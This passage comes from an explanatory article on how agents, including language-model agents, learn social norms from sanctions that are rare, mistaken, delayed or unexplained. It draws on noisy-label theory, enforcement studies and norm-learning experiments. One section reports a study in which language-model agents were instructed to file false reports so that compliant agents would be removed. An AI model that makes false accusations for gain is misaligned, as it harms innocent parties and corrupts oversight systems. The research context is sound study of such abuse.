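| Coordination | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% |
| All | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the most trouble with queues. It could stand in a zigzag if told to, but it rarely worked out that it should. People reached 88% on a sample of 25 norms. That figure counts only the best performance on each norm, so it shows that the task is possible but doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

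GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to learn from 173 unpunished moves is harder to explain. Its memory covered only the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps with sanctions, so it lost unpunished moves sooner than punished ones. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because other agents were breaking the rule it had inferred about three times per step, and its memory would have held around 30 of those violations at a time.

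The models may have learned most from being punished themselves partly because of how the test was designed. According to the paper's appendix, a model's own sanctions were reported in words in the prompt, while sanctions on others appeared as marks in the picture. The description of the models' memory also includes only the newcomer's own sanctions. A fairer comparison would present both kinds of sanction in the same way.

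Many of the models' final beliefs also included rules that didn't exist. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 stated, 43% were invented. For one norm, it correctly described the shape of the queue but invented an exit route and areas to keep out of. Weak enforcement would make invented rules much harder to get rid of. At an enforcement rate of 1%, even 173 unpunished moves would make such a rule only about six times less likely.

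Li and colleagues also tried to train the skill by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. The best method taught the model both to choose permitted moves and to judge other agents' moves, and raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7%.

Models like these would probably do badly under weak enforcement. If a model broke a norm 20 times during its 200 steps and only 10% of violations drew a sanction, it would have about two sanctions of its own to learn from.

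### Knowing a norm and obeying it

An agent that has identified a norm correctly may still break it. With the park's payoffs, littering pays not only at an enforcement rate of 25% but at any rate below 99%. (The payoffs and the 25% rate come from separate experiments in the same paper.)

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* suggests that litterers who infer the norm will stop littering to protect their scores, but the paper's payoffs give them little reason to stop. They have a much better reason to move to a park without punishers, which the paper also describes.

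Harsher penalties may not make up for weak enforcement. In theory, they can if they are harsh enough to make violations a losing choice on average, but people don't seem to respond to that average.

Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, ran four studies in which 816 participants in total were repeatedly tempted to break a rule. They compared a policy of frequent inspections and small fines with one of rare inspections and large fines, and set the fines so that both policies cost a violator the same on average. Frequent inspections prevented more violations, even when the researchers announced the fine sizes in advance. The advantage was greater for people who broke the rule more often without enforcement. It was also greater when inspections were rarer, and it vanished when the inspection rates were moderate.

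The result fits earlier findings that people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare events. A policy that fines violators 10 points with a 10% chance and one that fines them 100 points with a 1% chance both take an average of 1 point per violation. But after 20 violations, only 12% of people under the first policy would never have been fined, compared with 82% under the second.

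Similarly, drivers who got a speeding ticket cut their rate of speeding by about a third, but more than doubling the fine had only a limited additional effect.

Frequent enforcement also makes a norm easier to identify. A larger fine doesn't help a Bayesian observer, who infers the norm from how often people are punished.

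## What happens when agents who comply are punished by mistake?

The effect on learning depends mainly on which acts are mistakenly punished. Mistakes spread over many kinds of harmless acts make real norms harder to detect, but a learner can compensate by observing for longer. If the same harmless act keeps being punished, however, there appears to be a norm against it, and longer observation only makes the learner more confident in a norm that doesn't exist.

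According to a paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), empirical studies have found that many sanctions stem from errors, late reactions or blind revenge. Others are counterpunishment, or strategic retaliation. A park resident in a foul mood may yell at anyone, so such mistakes are scattered, whereas counterpunishment falls on people who have just rebuked somebody. If litterers often yell back when rebuked, a newcomer could conclude that the park forbids rebukes.

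### Scattered mistakes

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagine a customs officer learning to recognise smugglers by their appearance. During training, inspectors search every traveller and tell the officer who was smuggling. Some verdicts are wrong, because a search misses contraband or somebody has planted it in an innocent traveller's bag.

Suppose a share η of the verdicts, chosen at random, are wrong, and the officer picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest verdicts. The right rule disagrees with a share η of them, while a rule that misjudges a share d of the travellers disagrees with η + d(1 − 2η). The number of examples the officer needs to detect the difference, d(1 − 2η), grows with 1/(1 − 2η)². If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, the officer needs about 1.6 times as many examples as the same formula gives for perfect verdicts. At 40% it is 25 times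 as many, at 45% 100 times, and at 50% the verdicts carry no information. As long as η is below one half, the officer doesn't need to know it in advance, because the best rule's rate of disagreement is a good estimate of it.

This method assumes that smugglers and honest travellers are equally likely to get a wrong verdict. But in the earlier park example of 1,000 acts with 25% enforcement, about 74% of litterers go unpunished, while only 1% of other acts draw a sanction. The rule "no littering" conflicts with about 47 outcomes: 37 unpunished acts of littering and 9.5 sanctions for other acts. "No norm at all" conflicts only with the 22 sanctions. The customs officer's method would therefore choose "no norm at all".

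*Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, allows the two error rates to differ and requires only that they add up to less than 1. For norms, the errors are an unpunished violation, with probability 1 − s, and a punished compliant act, with probability e. The condition (1 − s) + e < 1 simplifies to s > e, which means violators must be punished more often than compliers. If mistaken punishment is equally likely for everyone, s − e equals (1 − e)r, so any enforcement rate r above zero is enough.

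The learner also has to lower its cut-off. If it calls an act forbidden only when more than half of its occurrences draw a sanction, it will never find a norm with 25% enforcement. By Natarajan and colleagues' result, the right cut-off is halfway between the two sanction rates, at (s + e)/2, or about 13% here. Equivalently, the learner can weight its disagreements, counting 0.87 for each sanction that a rule fails to explain and 0.13 for each unpunished violation. "No littering" then scores about 13 and "no norm at all" about 19, so the learner correctly chooses "no littering", which has the lower score. On one artificial dataset, the researchers' methods were over 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels corrupted.

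A learner that doesn't know the rates can still rank acts by how likely they are to be forbidden. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) explains that errors of this type don't change the order of the cases, and that the only difficulty is choosing the cut-off. A newcomer could be confident that littering is more likely to be forbidden than feeding the ducks without knowing whether either is forbidden.

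### How much feedback outweighs the mistakes?

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, give a formula for a learner that hears both approval and disapproval. Their agent is learning a game, and a teacher sometimes labels its last action "right" or "wrong". Each label is correct with probability C, the consistency of the feedback. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, then:

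P(the action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

To apply this to norms, let Δ be the number of disapprovals of an act minus the number of approvals. The formula then gives the probability that the act is forbidden, if the learner initially thought it as likely to be forbidden as not. The table shows the smallest Δ that makes the learner at least 95% sure. The third column gives the average number of labels the learner needs if it stops as soon as Δ reaches that value or its negative.

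| Consistency | Net count for 95% confidence | Labels needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 37 |
| 0.55 | 15 | 136 |

Going from 0.6 to 0.55 halves the distance from chance and nearly quadruples the number of labels needed, much as Angluin and Laird's result predicts.

The formula uses only the difference between the number of disapprovals and the number of approvals. At C = 0.8, a learner is 98.5% sure after three disapprovals and no approvals, and equally sure after 103 disapprovals and 100 approvals. But a teacher who is right 80% of the time would almost never produce such an even split, so a learner that sees one should doubt its value of C before trusting the answer.

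The formula also needs both kinds of label. The park's punishers never praise anybody, so the count for feeding the ducks can only go up. After three mistaken yells, a learner with C = 0.8 would be 98.5% sure of a norm against feeding the ducks, even if thousands of people had fed them without being yelled at. Counting silence as approval doesn't fix this, because the formula assumes that labels are equally reliable for permitted and forbidden acts. At 25% enforcement, littering would be wrongly labelled as approved 74% of the time. The likelihood ratios s/e and 1 − r work better here because they treat sanctions and silence separately.

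Griffith and colleagues tested their method on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, where the agent learned from both the game's score and a simulated teacher. When the teacher was always right but labelled only a tenth of the actions, the agent's results improved by 21% of the possible gain in Pac-Man and 16% in Frogger. When the teacher labelled every action but was right only 55% of the time, the agent's results did not clearly improve in either game.

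This suggests that rare but accurate sanctions are better for a newcomer to a park than frequent but unreliable ones. The theory also supports this, because labeling every tenth action perfectly provides about 14 times as much information as labeling every action with 55% accuracy.

They also gave the agent wrong values of C. When the true value was 0.8, an agent that assumed 0.55 learned little better than one without a teacher. Assuming perfect consistency helped in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can lead to bad choices, especially when feedback is rare. In norm learning, an agent that assumes C = 0.9 accepts a norm at a net count of 2, but if C is really 0.6, it will be right only 69% of the time.

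The language-model newcomer in Li and colleagues' test gives a confidence score for its belief at every step. A version of the test with mistaken sanctions could therefore show whether its confidence falls as it should.

### The bench by the bin

Suppose a park bench stands next to an overflowing bin. The wind blows wrappers under the bench, and residents blame whoever is sitting there. They yell at 20% of sitters, although the park has no rule against sitting on the bench.

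A real norm against sitting there, enforced about 19% of the time, would also lead to yells at 20% of sitters. A learner that sees only who sat down and who was yelled at can't tell the two cases apart. If it assumes r = 25% and e = 1%, then after 100 sitters and 20 yells, the odds it gives to the norm being real rise by a factor of more than a billion billion.

The theory of scattered mistakes doesn't cover this case. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) notes that earlier guarantees applied only to errors that are uniform or depend solely on the true class, and extends the theory to errors that depend on the individual case. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items, both of which belong to the category the learner is trying to identify. The labels are wrong 60% of the time for the rare item and 48% of the time for the common one. Fewer than half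 of all labels are wrong, but a rule that excludes the rare item fits them better than the true rule.

Weak enforcement makes a learner more likely to infer a false norm against sitting on the bench. At r = 98%, the halfway cut-off is about 50%, so the learner would dismiss the yells at 20% of sitters. At r = 25%, the cut-off falls to 13%, which lets the learner detect a weakly enforced norm but also leads it to accept the false one, because 20% is now above the cut-off.

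The newcomer needs to know more than how often people yell at sitters, and the circumstances may be enough. If a third of sitters have wrappers at their feet and people yell only at those sitters, the yells are about litter. But the newcomer has to think to record the wrappers, and a learner that records only acts would miss them.

It can also note who yells. Suppose ten residents punish littering and pass the bench equally often, but one resident does all of the first eight yells there. If all ten enforced a norm against sitting equally, the chance of this would be one in ten million. This suggests a personal grievance but doesn't prove one, because some real norms have only a few enforcers, such as the waiters who punish customers for not tipping.

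*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) mentions that researchers also estimate error rates from clean labels or redundant noisy ones. In the park, a clean label might be an apology from a resident who realises that the wrapper blew in from the bin. Redundant labels would be the reactions of several witnesses to the same act. If five residents who all object to littering watch somebody sit on the bench and only one yells, the silence of the other four is evidence against a norm that forbids sitting there. The newcomer could also ask somebody, or see whether residents avoid the bench.

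### Pooling everybody's sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues give each agent a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees. In their berry-growing game, 16 agents can stun one another with a beam. The classifier learns as follows:

1. It takes every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, from the shared record of all agents.
2. It looks at the scene just before the decision and learns whether a zap followed.
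3. Each round of training uses a random sample of 32 zaps and 1,024 decisions not to zap, and gives the two groups equal total weight.
4. If its output for a new scene is at least 50%, the agent treats the behaviour as disapproved of.

With equal weighting, an ideal classifier gives a scene a score above 50% whenever it is punished more often than the average scene. In the example of 1,000 acts, the average is 2.2%, so the classifier would easily detect littering with 25% enforcement. But it would also flag a harmless act that was mistakenly punished 3% of the time, even though that rate is below the halfway cut-off of 13%.

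Pooling cancels individual agents' errors if the errors are independent and in different directions. Suppose each of 16 agents zaps anybody wearing a colour it dislikes, and each dislikes a different colour. A newcomer who met only one agent would infer a norm against the colour that agent dislikes. In the pooled record, each colour draws a zap only about 6% of the time, so no colour stands out, but a norm that all 16 agents enforce would stand out.

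Pooling doesn't cancel errors that the agents share. In these games, agents also zap one another to get at food, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that some classifiers at first learned something like "zap an agent that might compete with you for a berry". Adding more agents would only have made that pattern clearer.

The agents' errors also stop being independent once they act on what they have learned. Each agent is rewarded for punishing in line with its classifier and penalized for punishing against it, so an accidental pattern of punishment can become a real norm. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, but some groups settled on growing blue berries, which none of them preferred. By then the norm was no longer a mistake in the ordinary sense, because the group did punish agents that broke it. The false norm in the park could become real in the same way if newcomers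 learned to yell at people on the bench.

Even so, a shared record of sanctions helped in a second game, where agents clean up pollution. Groups whose classifiers learned from the full record did best, followed by groups whose classifiers learned only from sanctions the agents had seen themselves, and then groups without classifiers. The researchers suggest that learning from fewer examples made the norm harder to learn.

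They also had to stop training the classifiers after a fixed time. When training continued in the pollution game, the group's score rose early and then fell. One explanation they offer is that violations became rare as most agents began to cooperate, so stray zaps increasingly hit cooperators and the classifiers learned to recommend punishing them. The other is that the classifiers forgot how to classify behaviour that no longer occurred.

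### Agents that accuse others for gain

Some false accusations are deliberate. Angluin and Laird cite Kearns and Li's result that when an adversary chooses the errors, no learner can reliably get within 10% of the right rule once 10% of the examples are corrupt. Learning is possible at any error rate below 50% if the errors are random.

Ye and Steinhardt let language-model agents report one another for breaking norms, and their simplest system removed every reported agent. A score of 1 means that a system removed agents at random, and a higher score means that it removed violators sooner than compliant agents. When the researchers told half the agents to abuse the reports, the simplest system scored between 0.74 and 0.92 in the three settings. It was removing compliant agents sooner than violators, so Natarajan and colleagues' condition failed, and an onlooker who inferred norms from the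 removals could have learned them backwards. The agents didn't have to infer the norms, because their prompts stated them.

A system that checked reports and gave less weight to agents with a history of false ones scored between 1.83 and 2.23 against the same abuse. A newcomer could likewise give less weight to residents who often punish by mistake, but it would need a way to tell which sanctions were mistaken.

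### Mistaken punishment and obedience

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports an economics experiment on how mistaken punishment affects obedience. Participants decided whether to steal €10 from another player. Those who stole risked a €10 fine, and in some versions so did those who stole nothing.

In theory, the two errors weaken deterrence equally. If a violation gains g and the fine is f, somebody who cares only about average earnings will obey when f is greater than g/(s − e). The gap s − e also limits learning from noisy labels, and it is why the penalty for littering had to exceed 4 points to deter anybody.

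In the first study, 48 participants made decisions under several combinations of errors:

| Thieves who escape the fine | Innocent people fined | Participants who stole |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29.2% |
| 25% | 25% | 77.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 81.3% |
| 0% | 50% | 86.5% |

In the second study, each of 144 new participants made one decision. When half the innocent were fined, 91.7% of participants stole, compared with 75.0% when half the thieves escaped. This difference disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca adjusted participants' starting money to make the expected benefit of stealing comparable. Mistaken fines seem to have led to more theft because of how people value gains and losses at different levels of wealth.

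The researchers had also expected a "loss of guidance", because fining someone who obeys a rule undermines the rule's message. They found no sign of it, but their participants already knew what counted as stealing and how often errors occurred. A newcomer who has to infer the rule from the fines depends on them much more for guidance. The experiment shows that mistaken sanctions weaken the incentive to obey a known rule, but it doesn't show how they affect people's ability to discover one.

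### Which mistake costs more?

A learner that accepts a false norm gives up something it was allowed to do, as the Bayesian learner did when mistaken sanctions lowered its recall. A learner that misses a real norm breaks it, which may harm others and bring sanctions. If F is the cost of accepting a false norm and M is the cost of missing a real one, the learner should accept a norm when:

P(the norm exists) > F / (F + M)

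This is the same as a result on weighted errors that Natarajan and colleagues use. The table applies it to a learner that starts by giving a candidate norm odds of 1 to 100, and shows how many punished violations the learner needs at r = 25% if it sees no unpunished violations in between.

| | Probability needed | Sanctions needed (e = 1%) | Sanctions needed (e = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a real norm costs ten times as much | 9% | 1 | 2 |
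| Both mistakes cost the same | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| Accepting a false norm costs ten times as much | 91% | 3 | 4 |

The 9% threshold makes sense for a single bench when there is another one nearby, but a newcomer that plays safe by using it for everything may give up too much. If it avoids 100 acts that each have a 9% chance of being forbidden, it gives up about 91 permitted acts to comply with about nine norms. Even if each of those acts is easy to do without, losing all of them could leave it unable to cross the park.

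The right threshold also depends on what the newcomer will use the norm for. If it only wants to avoid being yelled at, it doesn't matter whether the yells at the bench are mistaken, because the risk is 20% either way. But it matters a great deal if the newcomer is going to yell at other people for sitting there. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) argue that wrongful convictions deserve more weight than wrongful acquittals because convictions add the cost of punishment. The 91% threshold corresponds to the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A newcomer could reasonably keep off the bench after one yell, but it should find out about the wrappers before yelling at anyone else.

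## What happens when a sanction comes late or does not say what it is for?

A late sanction can leave a learner unsure which act was punished, and even a prompt one can leave it unsure which feature of the act was wrong if no reason is given. Suppose a park warden fines a visitor who has eaten a sandwich, dropped the wrapper, fed the ducks and sat on a bench in the past hour. If the warden doesn't explain the fine, an onlooker has to consider all four acts. If the warden instead yells the moment the wrapper hits the ground, the onlooker still has to decide whether the yell was about dropping a wrapper at all, dropping it on the grass or dropping it near the pond.

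### How far back should a learner look?

Counting learners deal with delay through the window size, which sets how far back they look. In the restaurant simulation, the observer tried several window sizes, with 20 searches for norms. The table shows how often tipping was the only candidate it found:

| Window size | Tipping was the only candidate | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | about 4 |
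| 2 | 30% | more than 2 |
| 3 | 55% | fewer than 2 |
| 5 | 85% | 1 |

With a window of one, the observer found tipping along with other candidates in a further 65% of searches and missed it in the remaining 30%.

A wider window helps here because the offence is an omission: the customer didn't tip. An observer that sees only "pay" before a yell could suspect that the customer left out any of the things others do around the time they pay. One that sees the whole visit (arrive, order, eat, pay, depart) can compare it with visits that drew no yell and find that only the tip is missing. Widening the window from five to ten didn't help further, because no customer did more than five different things before a sanction.

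Customers outside a simulation don't follow a fixed script. For prohibitions, a wider window mostly adds more candidate norms. Three different acts before a yell give the park agents six candidates. Ten different acts would give them 55, and all would score 100% after the first sanction.

The window is measured in acts rather than time steps. If a customer eats for ten time steps, the observer records a single act, so a waiter's delay does no harm as long as the customer does nothing else in the meantime. But if the customer leaves and runs five errands before the waiter reaches them, a window of five acts contains only the errands and no longer the meal.

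Memory sets a stricter limit, since no window can include an act that the observer has forgotten. This probably explains why the restaurant agent with a fixed memory of five time steps needed 99 searches to find the tipping norm, while the one that could lengthen its memory needed 28. Five steps may be too few to cover both a meal and the yell that follows it. When the fixed memory was longer, being able to adjust it made no significant difference. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* gives an extreme version of the same problem as a case its method can't handle: a speeding ticket that arrives two days later. A memory long enough to include the offence would also include everything else the driver did in those two days.

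### What delay costs a Bayesian learner

Cranefield and colleagues assume that any sanction comes immediately after the step that broke the norm. They note that without this assumption the learner would have to consider the possible ways of matching sanctions to earlier violations.

The calculation is simple when there is only one violation. Suppose a deserved sanction is equally likely to arrive at any of k steps, starting with the step of the violation, and the learner sees exactly one sanction during those steps.

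- If there is no norm, the sanction is a mistake, and the chance of a mistake at that step is e.
- If the norm exists, either the violation went unpunished and the sanction is a mistake, which has probability (1 − r)e, or the sanction is deserved and happened to arrive at that step, which has probability r/k.

The other steps, at which nothing happened, are equally likely in both cases and cancel out. Dividing the second probability by the first gives:

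likelihood ratio = r/(ke) + 1 − r

When k = 1, this ratio is s/e. At an enforcement rate of 98% and a mistaken-sanction rate of 1%, it falls from about 98 for an immediate sanction to 9.8 for one spread over ten steps. At 25% enforcement, it falls from 25.75 to 3.25.

If k is 100, the ratio is exactly 1 at any enforcement rate. A visitor can expect one mistaken sanction in 100 steps, so a single sanction in that time would be unsurprising even if the norm did not exist. Sanctions support the norm only if there are more of them than mistakes alone would produce.

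Delay also makes norms harder to learn when enforcement is weak. The table shows how many violations a learner needs to see for the odds that a norm is real to rise a hundredfold. The figures are calculated in the same way as the earlier ones for immediate sanctions, with e still at 1%. They assume that violations are far enough apart for the learner to treat each one separately.

| Sanction may arrive at any of | r = 98% | r = 25% | r = 5% |
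|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.0 | 7.4 | 80 |
| 10 steps | 2.1 | 23 | 430 |
| 30 steps | 3.5 | 53 | 1,200 |

Spreading sanctions over 30 steps multiplies the number of violations needed to learn a norm by 3.5 when enforcement is nearly perfect, and by about 15 when the enforcement rate is 5%.

If violations come close together, the learner also has to work out which sanction belongs to which violation. If each sanction is either a response to one earlier violation or a mistake, two sanctions after five violations can be matched to them in 31 ways. For five sanctions after 20 violations, there are about 2.5 million ways, so a learner would have to approximate.

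These losses come from not knowing how long the delay was. If fines always arrive exactly two days late and the newcomer knows this, it can look up what the visitor was doing two days earlier, and the ratio goes back to 98. Even a constant delay of unknown length does little harm. A learner that gives equal weight to ten possible delays loses at most a factor of ten in the odds over its whole life, and a single punished violation at 25% enforcement more than makes up for that.

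It is much worse to assume that sanctions are immediate when they are not. Suppose punishers catch 98% of litterers but yell at some point over the next ten steps. Only about 11% of litterers get yelled at on the spot. A learner that expects 98% of violators to be sanctioned immediately rejects any norm for which fewer than 46% are, so it would conclude that the park has no norm against littering. It would also count most of the yells as evidence of a norm against whatever the litterers did next.

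### Credit assignment

Reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error, face the same difficulty when they are sanctioned with a lower score. They have to work out which of their earlier actions caused the drop, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

Many of these learners use a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which they multiply a future gain or loss for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a fine of 1 point that comes 100 steps after an act counts as 0.37 points against it, and one that comes 500 steps later counts as less than 0.01. A factor closer to 1 would keep the fine at nearly full size. But unrelated gains and losses during those 500 steps would also count nearly in full, and the learner would need many repetitions for them to average out.

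One remedy is an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent acts. When a sanction arrives, the learner spreads the blame over the acts in the record, with the most recent taking the largest share. This works like a time window with a gradual cutoff, and it can similarly lead the learner to blame the wrong act. If a fine for littering arrives while the visitor is feeding the ducks, feeding the ducks gets most of the blame.

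Other learners pass the blame back one step at a time. Over many repetitions, they learn to rate the step before the fine as bad, then the step before that. This can work over long delays, but only if the learner's view of its situation includes whether it has littered. Otherwise it can't tell being a litterer on the way to a fine from being any other visitor, and the blame doesn't get back to the littering.

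Prompt sanctions don't guarantee success either. In Li and colleagues' café test, reinforcement learners lost points immediately for each of their own violations. One version reached all its goals when the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, but reached only 10.7% of them with the penalties in place. It may have learned that heading for its goals led to penalties without learning which moves to avoid.

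### Speeding tickets that arrive months later

A speeding ticket can arrive very late and still make clear what it is for. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, used speeding tickets to study delay on its own. They followed drivers in a town near Prague where cameras measure the speed of every passing car. The cameras don't flash and have no warning signs, so many drivers probably learn they were caught only when the ticket arrives. The ticket gives the day, time and place of the offence.

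Delays varied for two reasons:

- At first, the police had not yet approved every camera, and later the staff fell behind. Some tickets therefore went out within days and others after as much as three months.
- From October 2015 to January 2017, the researchers arranged for the office to process each day's cases in random order. A random group of drivers had their tickets sent within four days, while the others typically waited two to four weeks.

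Drivers slowed down as soon as they received a ticket, and the effect lasted for the 24 weeks the study followed them. In the backlog period, the share of rides above the speed limit fell by 10.8 percentage points, or 44%, among drivers whose tickets went out between five days and four weeks after the offence. Delays of more than four, eight or twelve weeks made no detectable difference. In the randomised period, the share fell by 8.2 points, or 37%, for tickets sent five to 14 days after the offence, and sending them sooner didn't increase the drop. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2022) found a similar effect, with a ticket cutting the speeding rate by a third.

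Experts had expected delay to matter. Dušek and Traxler surveyed economists and criminologists who publish on crime and told them that tickets sent after one to two weeks cut the speeding rate by 10 points. On average, the experts predicted a cut of 15.6 points for tickets sent within four days and 6.6 points for those sent after four to eight weeks.

An early draft by Dušek and Traxler, from 2015, also reported that tickets worked more than twice as well if they arrived within a month. That draft predates nearly all the randomised tickets, so the later result deserves more weight. The evidence on the longest delays is still weaker than the rest, because those delays came from the backlog rather than random assignment.

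Late tickets did make drivers less likely to pay on time. About 72% of drivers whose tickets went out between five days and four weeks after the offence paid within the 15-day deadline. For tickets sent later, the share was five to seven percentage points lower. Dušek and Traxler suggest that a late ticket makes the authority look badly organised, so drivers expect less trouble if they don't pay. Delay therefore seems to have changed what drivers believed about how fines are collected without affecting what they learned about speeding.

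Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that punishment must be prompt because a shorter interval creates a stronger association between crime and punishment. Dušek and Traxler cite early psychological studies of children that also stressed promptness, although such studies typically measured delay in seconds. A learner that links events by how close together they happen needs a prompt sanction, but a driver who gets a late ticket can use the date on it to connect it to the offence.

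The study is limited as evidence about how people identify norms. The drivers presumably already knew that speeding was against the rules, so they learned how seriously the town enforced the limit. They would have had trouble inferring the limit itself from tickets. In the raw data, 13.5% of rides exceeded the limit but only 0.3% led to a ticket, an enforcement rate of about 2%. The speeding that went unticketed wasn't random either, because the authority ignores anything less than 14 km/h over the limit. Someone who learned only from tickets would eventually put the limit 14 km/h too high. An onlooker would learn nothing from the tickets, since they come by post.

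The study shows that a delay of weeks does little harm to learning when the sanction states its cause. Delay is a problem for the window, the Bayesian learner and the eligibility trace because it adds actions that could have caused the sanction, and a ticket that names the offence leaves only one. Every ticket in the study named the offence, so the study can't show how much harm ambiguity does.

### Exclusion without a reason

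Sanctions in the debate experiment by Wynn and colleagues are the opposite, immediate but unexplained. The newcomer and two residents discuss 50 exam questions, with three rounds on each. The newcomer sees the residents' reasoning before answering again if its latest message followed the norm. Otherwise, it gets only a refusal.

The newcomer, a small model (Gemma-3 4B), mostly watches the residents talk to each other at first and takes part more often as the experiment goes on. It answers more questions correctly when it can see the residents' reasoning, so it benefits from learning the norm.

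The researchers wrote 48 arbitrary norms that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Of these, 38 are about form, such as including a check mark or writing exactly three paragraphs. The other ten use invented words, for example requiring "drendal" in place of "and".

Most of the norms require an action, so the newcomer is usually refused for something it didn't do. As in the restaurant, it has to notice what the others do that it doesn't.

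#### Memory alone was not enough

The simplest newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the norms, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet, also largely failed with this design.

The newcomer's failure may be partly due to its instructions, which didn't mention a norm and told it to find constructive ways to re-establish dialogue if the other agents were unwilling to engage. A model could reasonably take this as advice to be friendlier or argue better, and never think of adding a check mark. The result shows that these models didn't look for a hidden rule unprompted, not that they looked for one and failed to find it.

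The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a second step in which a model edits the newcomer's message to fit the community. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match transcripts of the residents' conversations, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in words and then applies it.
- Theory of Mind keeps track of what each resident seems to believe about the norm.
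- Contrastive compares the residents' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal.

Direct Edit did best, with the newcomer following the norm in about 61% of cases. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the model that ran it, from 63% with Gemma 4 31B to 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. For the weaker models, copying the residents' style worked far better than trying to work out the rule.

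The type of norm mattered too. Newcomers followed norms that called for a small insertion 61% of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17%. For example, they included a check mark in 79% of cases but used the word "true" exactly twice in only 6%. (A separate table in the paper gives 55% and 5% for these two norms, apparently because it averages over different runs.) A newcomer can spot a check mark in a single resident's message but has to compare several messages to notice an exact count. Language models can also have trouble counting words even when they know the rule, so newcomers may have identified some of the norms they failed to follow.

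#### Copying everything

In the next experiment, the residents also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The models that followed the norm most often also copied the most habits. Theory of Mind and Contrastive, the two designs meant to attend to sanctions, copied habits somewhat less than the others but still copied them. In one case, the norm required a star symbol, and a resident habitually used the word "velmish". The Contrastive module inferred that every message must contain "velmish", so it adopted the habit and missed the norm.

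The newcomer had evidence that could have prevented this. The habits belonged to individual residents, so if one resident used "velmish" and the other took part in the debate without using it, the word couldn't be compulsory.

The newcomer's own experience is less helpful. Once the newcomer includes the star, "velmish" and everything else it has noticed, the residents answer it, and each answer seems to confirm that all of these are needed. To find out that one isn't, it would have to leave that one out. As long as copying takes little effort, a newcomer that cares only about getting answers has little reason to risk going unanswered.

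#### Making the habits expensive

Wynn and colleagues therefore gave the newcomer a reason not to copy the residents. They limited its messages to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the residents habits that take up a lot of space. One resident might open with a Shakespearean sonnet, and another might set out its reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied these habits would have little room left to answer or to follow the norm.

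Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly all combinations of model and module. For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the earlier tests, both fell by more than half with every module. They fell most for the combinations that had copied the most habits before. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying even when it put them at a disadvantage, and contrast this with preschool children, who copy pointless actions less in that situation.

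That reading is plausible, but the reported results cover accuracy and norm-following, not how often the newcomer copied elaborate habits such as opening a message with a sonnet. The newcomer may also have missed the norm even when it didn't write a sonnet, because a check mark is harder to notice in a message that begins with one. Counting the newcomer's sonnets would help to settle the question.

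### Why did the café test come out differently?

In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook an unenforced habit for the norm. One likely reason is that a red cross narrows down the mistake more than a refusal does. The newcomer still has to work out what was wrong with the move, such as its direction, timing or destination, but a refused 200-word message could be wrong in far more ways.

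The café newcomer can also see others break the norm, so it can compare a resident that has the habit and gets a cross with one that has the habit and gets no cross. The debate residents always comply, so the debate newcomer can study only its own violations.

Other differences make the two results hard to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol is a far stronger model than the ones in the debate, and it had already solved the same norms without the habit. It also had to state at every step what it thought the norm was, while the debate newcomer with only a memory never had to consider what the norm was.

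The tests also measure slightly different things. Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied a habit. Li and colleagues checked whether the model named the habit as the norm and whether it still reached its goals without a violation. A model that copied the habit but stated the norm correctly could have passed Li and colleagues' test, as long as the habit didn't interfere with its goals.

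The specificity of the sanction is probably part of the explanation, but measuring how much it matters would take an experiment with one model and two forms of sanction. For example, researchers could rerun the debate with residents that mark the sentence they object to, or rerun the café with a single cross at the end of each visit.

Neither test combined unexplained sanctions with weak enforcement. That combination would make it much harder to rule out unnecessary habits. When residents refuse every message that breaks the norm, a newcomer that suspects four features can leave out one at a time and learn in four messages which the norm requires. If residents refuse only 25% of such messages, a single answer is weak evidence that the omitted feature was unnecessary. The newcomer would need 11 answered messages without "velmish" to be 95% confident that the word was unnecessary, and another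 11 for each of the other habits.

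## What other evidence can make up for weak enforcement?

A newcomer that can't learn enough from sanctions can ask the residents, draw on its memory of other societies it has visited, break a suspected rule to see what happens, or watch what others avoid doing. A society can also have extra rules, which create more occasions for punishment and so give newcomers more sanctions to observe. Each of these helps with a different fault in enforcement. For example, asking is a good way to find out what an ambiguous sanction was for. Watching what others avoid can work even when there are no sanctions to observe.

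### Asking the neighbours

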